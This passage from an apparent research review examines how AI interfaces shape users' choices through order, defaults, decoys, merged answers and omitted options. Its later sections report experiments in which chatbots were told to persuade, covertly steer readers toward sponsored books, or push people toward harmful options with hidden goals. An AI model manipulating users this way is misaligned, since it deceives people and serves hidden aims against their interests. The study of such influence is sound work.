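"Lisbon" appears in all six plans and scores zero, because ln(6/6) = 0. "Scooter", used twice in only one plan, scores 2 × ln 6, about 3.6. One participant could tell from high-scoring words whether a business idea was about fashion or food packaging. But unusual words aren't necessarily the important ones. "Not" probably appears in every plan and would score zero, even where it reverses the advice. This feature was the least popular among the students.

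The third view lists similar sentences from different answers one below another and grays out any word that matches the word in the same position on the line above. One participant called it "shopping cart" mode because he could pick the best version of each sentence. It worked well for an outline, in which each line made sense alone, but the participant working on trademarks needed the surrounding text to understand each sentence.

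Gero and colleagues deliberately kept all the text on the page, so their study didn't test an interface that removes repeated text. Removing it would save more reading but also hide how many answers agree. A count such as "in 5 of 6 plans" could restore that information.

### Merged answers and products that ask several models

A model could also read all the answers and write one text that marks where they conflict. The parent would then read perhaps 500 words instead of 2,400.

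Design Compass' *Perflexity Model Council, combining answers from multiple AIs* (2026) explains that Model Council, a feature from the AI search company Perplexity, sends one question to three models at once. A separate model then combines the replies into a single answer and shows where they agreed and differed. According to *Perplexity Launches “Model Council” to Cross-Validate AI Answers Across Top Models*, the feature launched for subscribers to Perplexity's Max plan and used models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0. These details date from early 2026, so the models have probably changed since.

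Microsoft has a feature with the same name in Researcher, a report-writing agent in its Copilot app, but the design is different. It keeps each model's full report and adds a summary of where the reports agree, where they diverge and what each one contributes. In August 2026 it was open only to members of Frontier, Microsoft's early-access program.

AskAnyModel shows replies from several models side by side and leaves the comparison to the user. iTouch.hu's *AI modellek összehasonlítása egy ablakban*, an October 2026 promotional article, describes it as a subscription to more than 50 models that can send one prompt to several of them. AskAnyModel also shows how long each reply took and its length in tokens, the word-pieces that models process. Neither figure measures accuracy, although the article suggests using them to decide quickly which model is most accurate.

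A merged answer can bring back the problem that several answers were meant to solve, because the user again reads one confident text in which a model has decided which conflicts to mention and how to resolve the rest. Suppose the model has an independent 90% chance of mentioning each real conflict. If the replies conflict on five points, it will miss at least one of them 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). Microsoft's design is the safer of the two because users can open the original replies and may notice what was missed. But full research reports are long, and many people will probably read only the summary.

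Merging can also combine parts that don't belong together. One plan might suggest a cheap hotel far from the center because it includes a rental car, while the other five rely on trams. Combining the first plan's hotel with the others' transport would leave the family far from the center without a car.

Product Hunt's launch text for Perplexity's feature refers to "a higher-confidence answer", and Microsoft tells users that they can choose "with higher confidence". Neither description includes test results on whether users make better decisions. Leading models often make the same mistakes, so agreement among three of them justifies less confidence than it seems to.

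### Offering directions before the work starts

Comparing six one-line ideas takes much less effort than comparing six finished plans. The parent could choose between "beaches", "museums" and "a bit of everything" and then read one plan. Short options also help people who can't yet say what they want.

*From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (Xie and Qi, 2026) compared two ways for an AI to help people browsing social media posts. The researchers filled each feed with two or three kinds of content, such as food and fashion. For 14 people, the AI described this imbalance and offered three or four clickable directions, such as "Surprise me with something completely new". It asked at most one follow-up question and then gradually mixed in new posts. Another 14 people had the same AI in a chat panel, but it only asked "How can I help you?" and waited.

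| | AI opened with options | AI waited |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of content browsed | 7.4 | 4.1 |
| Characters typed (median) | 0 | 73 |
| Sense of agency (1–7) | 5.43 | 4.07 |
| Perceived control (1–7) | 5.14 | 4.89 (no significant difference) |

Seven of the 14 people with the waiting AI didn't open the chat panel in the first five minutes, and four of those seven later said they hadn't known what to say. In the other group, 13 of 14 used only the options in the first round. Of the nine who came back for a third round, four typed their own requests, so the options may have helped them work out what they wanted.

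Having options may not be what raised the agency score, because the AI also described the feed. One of the three agency questions asked whether people understood why the system recommended its content, and a description alone could have raised that answer. With 14 people per group, the true difference in agency could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.2 points. The sample is also too small to rule out a loss of about half a point in perceived control. Each person tried the feature only once. Both researchers have email addresses at Xiaohongshu, the social media company whose posts they used.

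People may also find it easier to ask for changes before they see something polished. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that creates small custom apps, such as a study aid or an event planner. Before building an app, the system can ask questions or show a written plan or a rough sketch. Afterwards, it can mark individual parts of the app and offer alternatives. In a preliminary study, one person said of a finished design, "my thinking converged on it".

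In the main study, 12 people made three apps each and acted on 139 of the 330 prompts they saw, or 42%. The rate for rough sketches was 47%. When people rated the preferences behind the prompts, they said 63% had come to mind only when they saw the prompt. Alternatives were the most popular technique, with nine requests for more of them and none to remove them, though one participant wanted "better questions, not more questions".

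People also valued some prompts they ignored, because an alternative could confirm that they liked what they already had. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the prompts led to better apps. Three participants then used the system for several days and settled into fairly stable preferences about how they wanted it to ask, but three people are too few to support a general rule.

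The same approach could suit an agent that carries out a long task. Before sorting 4,000 family photos, it could propose sorting them by date, by person or by event, and the user could reject a bad plan before the agent moved any files. However, a short plan leaves out its consequences. The user might choose "by person" without remembering that a quarter of the photos are landscapes. The agent could reveal this with little work by sorting 50 photos each way as a preview. Kim and colleagues' rough sketches have a similar purpose, but their study didn't compare people who chose between rival plans with people who received only one.

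## Order, position and defaults in a list of options

The choice argument depends on the presentation not determining which option the user picks. One way to test this is to change only how the interface arranges the options. A position effect is a change in how often people choose an option caused only by its place in the list. A default is the option that takes effect if the user does nothing.

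### Why people choose the first option

Suppose an AI suggests three restaurants for a birthday dinner, and most people pick the first. The AI may have put the best one first. People may have read only the first description, or they may have read all three and taken being listed first as a sign that the AI recommends that restaurant. Only the last two explanations are position effects. Shorter descriptions might help if people stop reading after the first restaurant. If they are following the AI's ranking, how well they choose depends on how good the ranking is.

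Counting how often people choose each position doesn't show why they choose it. In the email study by Buschek and colleagues, people who saw three suggestions chose 7.3% of those in first place, 5.6% of those in second and 4.0% of those in third. But the editor sorted the phrases by likelihood, so the first may have fitted best. It was also the easiest to accept, with a single press of the Tab key.

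Varying the order of the options separates the effect of an option's quality from the effect of its position. For example, 200 people could choose between a Thai restaurant and a pizzeria, with half of them seeing each order.

| Order shown | Chose Thai | Chose pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Thai first | 70 | 30 |
| Pizza first | 50 | 50 |

Across both orders, 60% chose Thai, 10 points above an even split, which reflects what people like. The first option also got 60% of the choices (70 plus 50 out of 200), so being listed first added another 10 points. Someone who saw only the top row would think that all 20 points above an even split came from people's preference for Thai.

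When the best option is always listed first, people who choose it for its quality can seem to be choosing it for its position. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answering GPQA Diamond's science questions chose the first of four options 38.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The paper treats this as a possible position bias, but the first option was always correct, so people may just have known some of the answers. On other multiple-choice questions, with the options in random order, they chose the first only 20.9% of the time.

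### What people read and what they trust

Randomizing the order of options doesn't show whether people ignored the lower ones or read them and deferred to the ranking. To find out, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, used eye tracking to record where students looked on Google's results pages as they answered ten questions. Before clicking on the first result, students had looked at the second 57% of the time and the fifth only 9% of the time. Lower results therefore lost many clicks because students hadn't looked at them. But students clicked on the first result much more often than the second, even though they looked at the two almost equally often overall.

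In a second phase, some students saw Google's normal order, some saw the top two results swapped, and others saw the whole page reversed. None of them suspected a change. Separate judges rated how promising each result looked. The table combines the normal and swapped pages and counts the searches in which a student clicked on exactly one of the top two results.

| More promising result | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
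|---|---|---|
| The first | 34 | 2 |
| Neither | 20 | 4 |
| The second | 15 | 9 |

Students usually clicked on the first result even when the second looked better, which Joachims and colleagues attribute to trust in Google's ranking. If only relevance had mattered, the bottom row would have been a mirror image of the top row.

The reversed pages show that people can partly correct for a bad order. Students read more results than usual, and the average position of their clicks moved down from 2.66 to 4.03. If they had kept choosing the same results regardless of position on a page of ten, the average would have moved to about 8.3, so their clicks moved about a quarter of that distance.

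Only 16 students provided usable eye-tracking data in this phase, so these figures are rough. The title of a later repeat summarizes its main result: *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*. People may trust a chatbot's ordering more or less than they trusted Google's in 2005.

Position probably matters less when people can easily read everything. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to make 50 choices each between two products. Seeing a product first raised its chance of being chosen by only 4 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. By contrast, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports a strong preference for early positions when people chose from 48 song titles in random order. The tasks differ in other ways too, but a set of three short answers seems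 more like the pair of products than the list of songs.

### Why defaults work

Defaults have a larger average effect. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 results from experiments with 73,675 people. When the choice had two outcomes, people chose an option about 27 percentage points more often if it was the default than if they had to opt in. The effect varied a great deal. It was clearly positive in 46 of the 58 results, unclear in ten and negative in two, and it tended to be larger for consumer purchases.

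There are three common explanations. Imagine that the birthday app opens with the Thai restaurant already selected and a "Book" button below it.

- **Effort.** Keeping the Thai restaurant takes one tap, and changing it takes two.
- **Implied endorsement.** The user assumes that the app selected this restaurant because it is a good choice.
- **Reference point.** The user starts to think of the Thai restaurant as theirs, and judges the pizzeria by what they would give up, such as the terrace.

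To compare these explanations, two trained raters estimated how strongly each one applied in each study. Defaults had larger effects where endorsement or a reference point seemed stronger, but effort made no clear difference. This is weak evidence against the effort explanation, because the ratings were rough and few of the studies varied how hard it was to switch. Large differences in effort could matter a lot. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box and later required a notarized statement.

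The 27-point figure also overstates what a designer could expect from removing a preselection. The analysis compared opt-out designs with opt-in designs, and both have a default. It left out comparisons with designs that make everyone choose, where the effect would probably be smaller.

*The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) found that defaults had a larger advantage when people decided quickly, and little or none when they took longer. A preselected reply to a text message is therefore likely to have more influence than a preselected treatment plan, if the patient takes time to decide.

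A "recommended" label makes the endorsement explicit but, unlike a default, still requires the user to choose. In the experiment by Cherep and colleagues, labels and offers such as "best seller" and free shipping raised the rate at which people chose a product by 9.9 points on average. Most of that increase seems to have come from one label, which called the product a top pick of the review site Wirecutter. People may have been responding to Wirecutter's reputation, which an AI's label on its own answer wouldn't have.

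### Accepting everything at once

Writing assistants often list several edits and offer to make them all. A writer can use any number of these edits, so they aren't rival answers, but an "accept all" button makes it much easier to take the whole set than to judge each one.

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested whether removing that shortcut helps. Students in a data science course wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1. Four were sound and four were deliberately flawed: one cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, one proposed irrelevant data, one misread the possible results, and one recommended the wrong structure. The researchers randomly assigned students to three designs.

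| Design | Accepted all eight | Accepted sound suggestions | Accepted flawed suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all, none or some | 32% | – | – |
| Decide on each one | 31% | 81% | 65% |
| Decide on each one and write a reason | 16% | 86% | 41% |

The first row has gaps because a software error stopped students who chose "some" from picking more than one suggestion, so only their initial choice is usable.

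Making students decide on each suggestion separately didn't noticeably reduce how often they accepted all of them, although with about 60 students per group, a real difference of 15 points could have gone undetected. Having to write a reason led them to accept far fewer flawed suggestions but about as many sound ones. Many of the reasons were as thin as "worth adding", and Tao and colleagues can't tell whether the effect came from the reasoning itself, the extra time, or the hint that some suggestions deserved doubt.

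Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many suggestions are bad. A decision is right if the student accepts a sound suggestion or rejects a flawed one. With four flawed suggestions out of eight, someone who accepts everything makes four right decisions. At the rates in the table, students who decided on each suggestion made 4.6 on average, and those who also wrote reasons made 5.8. If only one of the eight were flawed and the acceptance rates stayed the same, accepting everything would give seven right decisions, compared with 6.0 for deciding on each one and 6.6 for also writing reasons. Tao and colleagues note that current models make far fewer such errors than their experiment included, so "accept all" may often be sensible for small edits. It is a poor choice when one mistake can do serious damage, as an invented reference can in a research proposal.

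### When an AI agent shortens the list

Sometimes an AI agent narrows the options before the user sees them. It might look through 40 hotels on a booking site and show the user three. The site's order, labels and preselections can influence which three it picks.

In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), Cherep, Maes and Singh gave eight models a game that people had already played. Players spent points to uncover parts of a table showing the prizes in several baskets, then chose a basket. When the game offered one basket as a default, people took it 88% of the time and several models took it at least 99% of the time. People earned more points when they had the default, so taking it may have been sensible. The models' response to suggestions is more worrying. At the start of some rounds, the game suggested a basket picked at random, which people chose 37% of the time and the models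 chose between 62% and 99% of the time.

Newer models are still easy to sway. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, ran 3,600 simulated shopping trips with six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents chose between two products in each of six categories. They bought a preselected product 92% of the time with reasoning off and 86% with a high level of reasoning, compared with about 50% when nothing was preselected. A label saying a product had the highest customer satisfaction raised the figure to 96% without reasoning and 98% with it. Customer satisfaction is relevant information, though, so following that label isn't clearly a mistake. Following a preselection is harder to defend, because each product was preselected for half the agents.

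Order affects models less predictably than it affects people. In the two-product experiment by Cherep and colleagues, GPT-4.1 Nano was 89 points more likely to choose a product when it was shown first, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was 35 points less likely to. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines runs in which models compared two texts in both orders. In the median run, order decided the result for 40% of the pairs. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models favored the top of the list more as the number of options grew, although the right answers were spread evenly. People most want an agent's help with long lists. They also favor early positions in such lists, and in the experiment with 48 songs they did this much more than most of the models.

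Once an agent has dropped 37 of the 40 hotels, rearranging the last three can't bring back a good one. A better safeguard is to have the agent choose several times, with the hotels in a different order each time, and see which choices stay the same. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), an AI judge picking the best of several images changed its choice with the order on 54% of prompts. On the prompts where its choice stayed the same, its advantage over a random pick was more than twice its overall advantage. Users can also state their preferences. When Cherep and colleagues told shopping agents that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the labels lost nearly all their influence.

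### Shuffling, removing defaults and explaining the order

Shuffling the options for each user is essential for measuring position effects, and it keeps any one option from always getting the top place. But it doesn't stop users from favoring whatever comes first. If the AI's order is good, shuffling also removes useful information. Suppose the AI ranks three answers, and the first is right 60% of the time, the second 20% and the third 10%. Someone who reads only the top answer gets a right one 60% of the time with the ranked list and 30% with a shuffled one.

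In the search experiment, when the results were reversed, students clicked on fewer results per search (0.64, down from 0.80), and the ones they chose were less relevant on average. Ranking is therefore a reasonable starting point when the AI can predict what will suit the user, especially when the user is in a hurry.

The case is weaker when the order benefits someone else, such as a hotel that paid for the top place, or when the AI can't know what the user values. If the AI offers three ways to reply to an estranged brother, there is no particular reason to put the most common one first. Leaving all three unselected requires one extra tap, but it avoids suggesting that one of them is normal. But having to choose every time would be a nuisance when a phone keyboard suggests the next word.

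Saying what a ranking is based on preserves the information in the order and tells people how far to rely on it. A label such as "cheapest first" gives a traveler who cares about location a reason to read past the first option, which "recommended" doesn't. None of these experiments tested whether such labels reduce position effects, and people in a hurry may not read them. They would be most useful where two sensible orders conflict. For example, a list of possible causes of chest pain may start with a blocked heart artery if it is sorted by likelihood, or a torn aorta if it is sorted by danger, so a doctor needs to know which order the list uses.

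## Steering a choice by what the set contains and leaves out

If someone has already removed the option a user would have picked, the choice isn't the user's own, even if the remaining options are in a fair order and none is preselected. Users can read every option carefully, choose the best one and still pick what the person who compiled the set wanted. Adding options can also change which of the others people pick, though the evidence comes mainly from options described in numbers.

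### Leaving out the option the user wants

Suppose a travel insurer's AI assistant offers cover at levels from 0 (none) to 10 (everything). A customer wants level 5 and likes other levels less the further they are from it. The assistant shows only levels 7, 8 and 10, so the customer picks 7, the best option shown, and pays for more cover than they wanted.

Adding a "none of these" button may change nothing. If pressing it means traveling uninsured, a customer who wants level 5 still takes level 7, because level 7 is two levels from what they want and no insurance is five levels away. If their bank card already gives them level 4, they press the button. If the button brings up the other levels, they press it and choose level 5.

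Political theorists call this kind of power agenda control. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analyzed votes in which officials propose a budget and residents can only accept or reject it. If residents reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the law usually fixes in advance. Officials who want the largest possible budget can propose the highest one that at least half the voters find no worse than the fallback. In the insurance example, the customer accepts a level that is as far above 5 as the fallback is below it:

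highest acceptable level = 5 + (5 − fallback)

| Customer's fallback | Highest level they would accept |
|---|---|
| 0 (no insurance) | 10 |
| 2 | 8 |
| 4 (bank card) | 6 |
| 5 | 5 |

An insurer that wanted to sell an uninsured customer as much cover as possible would therefore show only level 10. The set of 7, 8 and 10 was somewhat better for the customer than that single offer.

Paradoxically, in the model, most voters can be better off if officials can impose some tax without asking them, because the tax guarantees some spending and so weakens the threat of having none. Likewise, a customer with automatic cover at level 4 would get a better offer than one who is free to refuse everything.

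Before 1987, when Oregon voters rejected a school budget, the fallback was often zero or very low. From 1987 through 1990, it was at least the previous year's spending, without adjusting for inflation. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this change sharply limited officials' ability to get large budgets approved by threatening voters with the alternative. By the same logic, a "none of these" option in an AI interface protects users only if choosing it leads to something useful.

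Unlike Oregon's voters, chatbot users can ask for more options or try another service. But the voters in the model know what they are missing, while the insurance customer may assume that level 7 is the lowest on sale.

An assistant can also narrow the set through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a shopping platform that asks about a feature on which its favored product does well. The user answers truthfully, and a recommender with no information about the sponsorship follows the answers. The recommender can still choose a worse product because the platform didn't ask about the feature the user cares about most. The insurer's assistant, for example, might ask about skiing and never about price. The paper tests the idea in a simulation without human participants, so it doesn't show how often real shoppers would mention the price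 themselves.

### Adding an option that hardly anyone picks

A decoy is an option that makes another one look better and that few people choose. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, give an example with three beers:

| Beer | Price of a six-pack | Quality rating out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 |
| Decoy | $1.80 | 40 |

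The target costs the same as the decoy and is better, so there is no reason to buy the decoy. The competitor doesn't beat the decoy as clearly, because it costs more. In choices that 153 business students made across six kinds of product, adding a decoy raised the target's share by about 9 percentage points on average, although only about 2% of choices went to the decoy. This gain is called the decoy effect, and it is unusual because a new option normally takes customers away from the existing ones.

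One explanation is that the decoy widens the range of ratings. When the ratings run from 40 to 70, the gap between 50 and 70 may look smaller. The decoy also gives people an easy reason to choose the target, since the target clearly beats the decoy. The effect was weaker when 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys. The targets' share differed by only 3 points, perhaps because students repeated their earlier choices.

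The compromise effect is people's tendency to choose an option more often when it is in the middle of the set. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, asked students to choose between calculators that cost the same but differed in number of functions and chance of needing repair within two years.

| Calculators shown | Share choosing the one with 16 functions |
|---|---|
| 8 functions (1% chance of repair), **16 (3%)**, 24 (5%) | 48% |
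| **16 (3%)**, 24 (5%), 32 (7%) | 26% |

The calculator was the same in both sets. Across 11 such comparisons, being in the middle raised an option's share by 17.5 points on average. This also worked when the extreme option was unavailable. When students read about a battery they couldn't choose, the share choosing the battery that it put in the middle rose from 40% to 66%. An AI travel agent might get the same effect by mentioning a luxury hotel and adding that it is full.

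The insurer's set of 7, 8 and 10 puts level 8 in the middle, so some customers who want level 5 may buy 8 rather than 7. A set of 3, 5 and 7 would make level 5 the compromise.

### Failed replications and long answers

Two 2014 papers cast doubt on how widely the decoy effect applies. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports 38 studies, 37 of which fit the table below.

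| How the study described the options | Studies with a significant decoy effect |
|---|---|
| Numbers only | 4 of 5 |
| Numbers, with pictures or words for at least one attribute | 2 of 5 |
| At least one attribute without a number | 0 of 27 |

In one study, people chose between a 73% chance of winning $12 and a 28% chance of winning $33. Adding a 28% chance of $30 as a decoy raised the share choosing the $33 gamble from 21% to 37%. When a shaded wheel showed the chances instead, the decoy raised the share only from 34% to 35%. Decoys also had little effect when people read descriptions of restaurants. Adding a restaurant with slightly worse food and even ruder service than one of the options raised that option's share only from 47% to 49%.

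A decoy may even make people less likely to choose the option it was meant to promote. When people tasted cherry and grape drinks, the share choosing grape dropped from 53% to 39% if a watered-down grape drink was also on offer, though this result was just short of statistical significance. *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) reports 91 further attempts to produce the decoy effect, only 11 of which reliably produced it. Meaningful verbal descriptions and pictures made the effect substantially smaller.

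The original authors replied that many of the failed studies didn't meet the conditions the effect depends on. People must have no strong preference between the two main options and must notice that the decoy is worse than the target. The effect also weakens if people differ widely in which attributes they care about, or if they strongly like or dislike the decoy. This is a fair defense of the effect's existence, but it means the effect applies much more narrowly. Their 1982 paper had predicted that a decoy's inferiority might matter less with more options or attributes, because people would find it harder to spot.

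Long AI answers rarely meet these conditions. Three drafts of a cover letter differ in tone, structure and examples, and one is seldom worse than another in every way. Decoys are therefore probably a minor concern for essays and emails. They matter more when a chatbot turns a comparison into a table of prices and ratings, where the effect is most reliable. The 2014 papers tested only decoys, and Simonson's options were pairs of numbers, so neither settles whether the compromise effect holds for options written in prose.

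### Do people pick the middle image?

If the compromise effect applies to pictures, a grid of AI images could draw people toward the least unusual one. In *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, Chen and Jiao (2026) showed 50 people sets of eight posters, arranged at random, and asked which they liked most. The researchers had ranked the posters for each theme from sparse to busy. Wide sets covered the whole range, and narrow sets stayed near its center. People chose a central poster in 56% of the wide sets and 34% of the narrow ones. Chen and Jiao conclude that more varied sets push people toward the middle.

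The 56% for wide sets and the 34% for narrow sets aren't directly comparable. The paper lists two central posters in each wide set and four in each narrow set, but it gives the chance of picking one at random as 25% for both. That is correct for the narrow sets only if the researchers counted picks of just two of the four. In that case, if the other two were equally popular, people chose a central poster in about 68% of narrow sets. If the researchers counted all four, the chance was 50%, and people chose central posters less often than they would have at random.

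The 56% figure for wide sets is more reliable, since it is more than twice what random picks would give. But people may like moderately busy posters and would have liked them just as much when shown one at a time. Simonson avoided this problem by moving the same calculator from the middle of a set to the end, whereas here the central posters stayed central. Chen and Jiao acknowledge that the compromise effect could explain their result. They also made the posters by hand to control the variation between them, so the study shows little about how people choose among the less predictable images that AI produces.

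Chen and Jiao suggest that interfaces could enlarge unusual designs or show them in a separate panel. This might lead to more varied choices, but it would also steer people, and someone who wants a conventional poster doesn't need that.

### AI assistants that favor some options

Recent experiments show that an AI assistant can steer people strongly even when the alternatives stay on the screen. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a catalog of more than 5,000, using either a search page or a chatbot running one of five leading models. The system picked a fifth of the books at random and promoted them as sponsored. The last column gives the average share of the books participants named as promoted that were actually promoted, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

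| How the system promoted the books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

About 20% of people would have chosen a sponsored book by chance, so placing them first had little effect, while persuasion had a very large one. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% with labels wasn't statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't connect them with how the chatbot was arguing.

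The chatbots praised the sponsored books, but playing down the others predicted success better. They added caveats to the other books or gave them short, flat descriptions, which left readers little reason to choose them. In the openly persuasive version, descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so this pattern doesn't prove which tactic changed people's minds.

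Two smaller experiments had similar results. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), a chatbot discussed two products while favoring one. About 36% of people would have chosen differently if it had favored the other product. Although 61% noticed the steering, it still affected their choices. Steering is probably easier to spot with two products than with a long list of books.

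In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people invented scenarios with four options each, one best and three harmful. After talking to an AI with a hidden goal, people switched to a harmful option in about 60% of financial scenarios. With a neutral AI, they did so in 28% or 36% (the paper gives both figures). In emotional scenarios, such as how to handle a conflict, the figures were about 42% and 13%. Most people found the manipulative AI helpful, and at most 29% in any group mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, though nobody asked them about this directly. Everyone rated all four options before and after the conversation, so seeing the best option wasn't enough to protect them.

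These three experiments varied what the AI wrote about the options or where it placed them, so they don't measure the effect of leaving an option out. Omission may be even harder to detect than, say, gushing praise, because nothing on the screen shows that a book is missing.

### When curation becomes manipulation

Someone who asks for a hotel doesn't want to see all 400 in the city, so leaving options out isn't manipulation in itself. Sabour and colleagues define manipulation as covert influence toward a hidden objective, often by exploiting people's biases or emotions. That definition depends on intent and concealment. They define persuasion as open guidance through arguments. The user's interests and how easily they can see more options also matter, and none of these four factors alone is enough to settle whether an omission is manipulative.

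**Intent.** The customer who wants level 5 is equally badly off whether the insurer hid it to make money or its software failed to find it. Romer and Rosenthal note that a school superintendent who pushes for a large budget may sincerely believe that the community needs it. Intent still matters to someone who cares only about outcomes, because it is a good guide to what happens next. A company that profits from an omission has a reason to find a new way to hide the option, while one that made a mistake can correct it.

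**Disclosure.** Telling people about a bias respects their ability to decide for themselves, and someone who knows that an insurer shows only its higher levels can shop elsewhere. But the "Sponsored" labels had only a weak effect, which is a strong argument against relying on disclosure alone. Labeling a favored option also doesn't show users what was left out. A notice such as "Showing 3 of 11 levels" would be more useful, although none of these experiments tested one.

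**The user's interests.** A pharmacy's assistant serves the patient when it leaves out a drug the patient is allergic to. Promoting one book over another can matter to a few people even if they would enjoy both. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as likely as others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead, but the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points when they learned which books the chatbot had promoted. Steering can also benefit users without leaving the choice to them. An app that secretly hides every dessert may improve someone's diet, but the choice is theirs only if they asked for desserts to be hidden.

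A "show others" button gives users a better fallback if they dislike the options shown, which weakens the power of whoever chose the set. However, it helps only people who suspect something is missing, and few people in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study thought of alternatives by themselves. A button that describes the other options, such as "8 more levels, from 0 to 9", would help more than one that says only "more".

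In most clear cases, the reason for leaving an option out determines whether the omission is acceptable. An assistant that drops a hotel because the user would reject it saves them time, but dropping it because they would probably choose it takes the decision away from them. The difficult cases are options that users would choose and later regret, such as a loan they can't repay. If the assistant says that it left out the loan and explains why, the user can disagree and look for it elsewhere, which they can't do if the assistant removes it silently.

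### Bias that nobody intended

AI systems also leave out good options without anyone intending it. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), AI agents shopped for customers in a simulated market, and most models contacted only a few businesses even when their searches returned more. Longer lists of search results led to worse choices, partly because the agents tended to accept early offers. Werner and colleagues point out that a model may also favor some products because its training data covered them more.

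An experiment can help distinguish this kind of bias from commercial steering. The company randomly chooses which products are sponsored, as Salvi and colleagues did, and checks whether the sets change. If a hotel appears more often when it is paying, sponsorship is affecting the set. If small hotels are missing no matter who pays, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in the training data or the search, and removing the sponsors won't fix it.

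Outsiders usually can't run this test, because they don't control the sponsorship or see the system's instructions. They can send the same request many times and count which options appear, but the counts won't show why others are missing. Salvi and colleagues recommend independent audits and separating recommendations from commercial goals. That separation would also have to cover the questions an assistant asks.

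## Anchoring and opinion change with one or several writing suggestions

When someone writing a letter types "Closing Main Street to cars would" and pauses, an AI assistant may suggest "make it safer for children". Experiments have found that suggestions like this can affect the letter's wording, the points it makes and what the writer believes afterwards. It is much less clear whether adding a second and third suggestion would weaken these effects, because hardly any of the experiments varied how many suggestions people saw.

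### Why an alternative should weaken an anchor

*Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (Strack and Mussweiler, 1997) proposes that an anchor works by bringing to mind reasons that fit it. Someone who considers whether a used car is worth £5,000 thinks of facts that would justify that price, such as its low mileage, and still has them in mind when naming their own price. A writing suggestion could work the same way. "Safer for children" may remind the writer of a near miss outside the school, but not of the baker who depends on passing drivers.

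If so, thinking of reasons against the anchor should weaken its effect. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer asked 60 German car experts to value a used car after mentioning a price of either 2,800 or 5,000 marks. Experts who heard the higher price gave higher valuations. The gap was much smaller among those who first had to give reasons against the price they had heard.

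In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with conflicting results on whether it deters murder. People tended to find the study that supported their own side more convincing, even when told to be as unbiased as possible. The bias shrank when they were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction.

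The alternative doesn't have to be the exact opposite. Hirt and Markman found in *Multiple Explanation* (1995) that explaining a second possible outcome made people's predictions less biased toward the first, as long as the second seemed plausible. By that logic, a suggestion about delivery vans could reduce the influence of "safer for children" even if it takes no side, but an implausible objection wouldn't.

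Asking people for too many alternatives can strengthen the bias it is meant to reduce. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker asked people to list either two or ten ways an event could have turned out differently. Listing ten increased hindsight bias, the feeling that a known outcome was predictable all along. People found it hard to think of ten, and seem to have concluded that the event could hardly have gone any other way.

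An assistant that supplies the alternatives removes this difficulty, since three objections to a car-free street take only seconds to read. But a reader can dismiss a supplied objection without thinking about it, whereas the car experts had to search their own knowledge for objections and so probably believed the ones they found. In *ArguMentor* (2024), however, people who used a tool that adds counterarguments to opinion articles came up with more claims and counterarguments themselves than people with a baseline version. They were reading someone else's article, though, and a writer halfway through a sentence may have less patience.

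### Phrases as ideas, words as predictions

The length of a suggestion affects how people treat it. In an early experiment, Arnold, Gajos and Kalai (*On Suggesting Phrases vs. Predicting Words for Mobile Text Composition*, 2016) had 20 students write restaurant reviews on two phone keyboards. Both keyboards offered the same three next words, but one also previewed the five words likely to follow each, so a student saw "it is a great place to" instead of "it".

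| | Single words | Phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the review that students inserted from suggestions | 28% | 45% |
| Words that were on offer when the student entered them, whether tapped or typed | 51% | 63% |
| Agreement that suggestions gave them ideas (1–5) | 2.2 | 3.0 |

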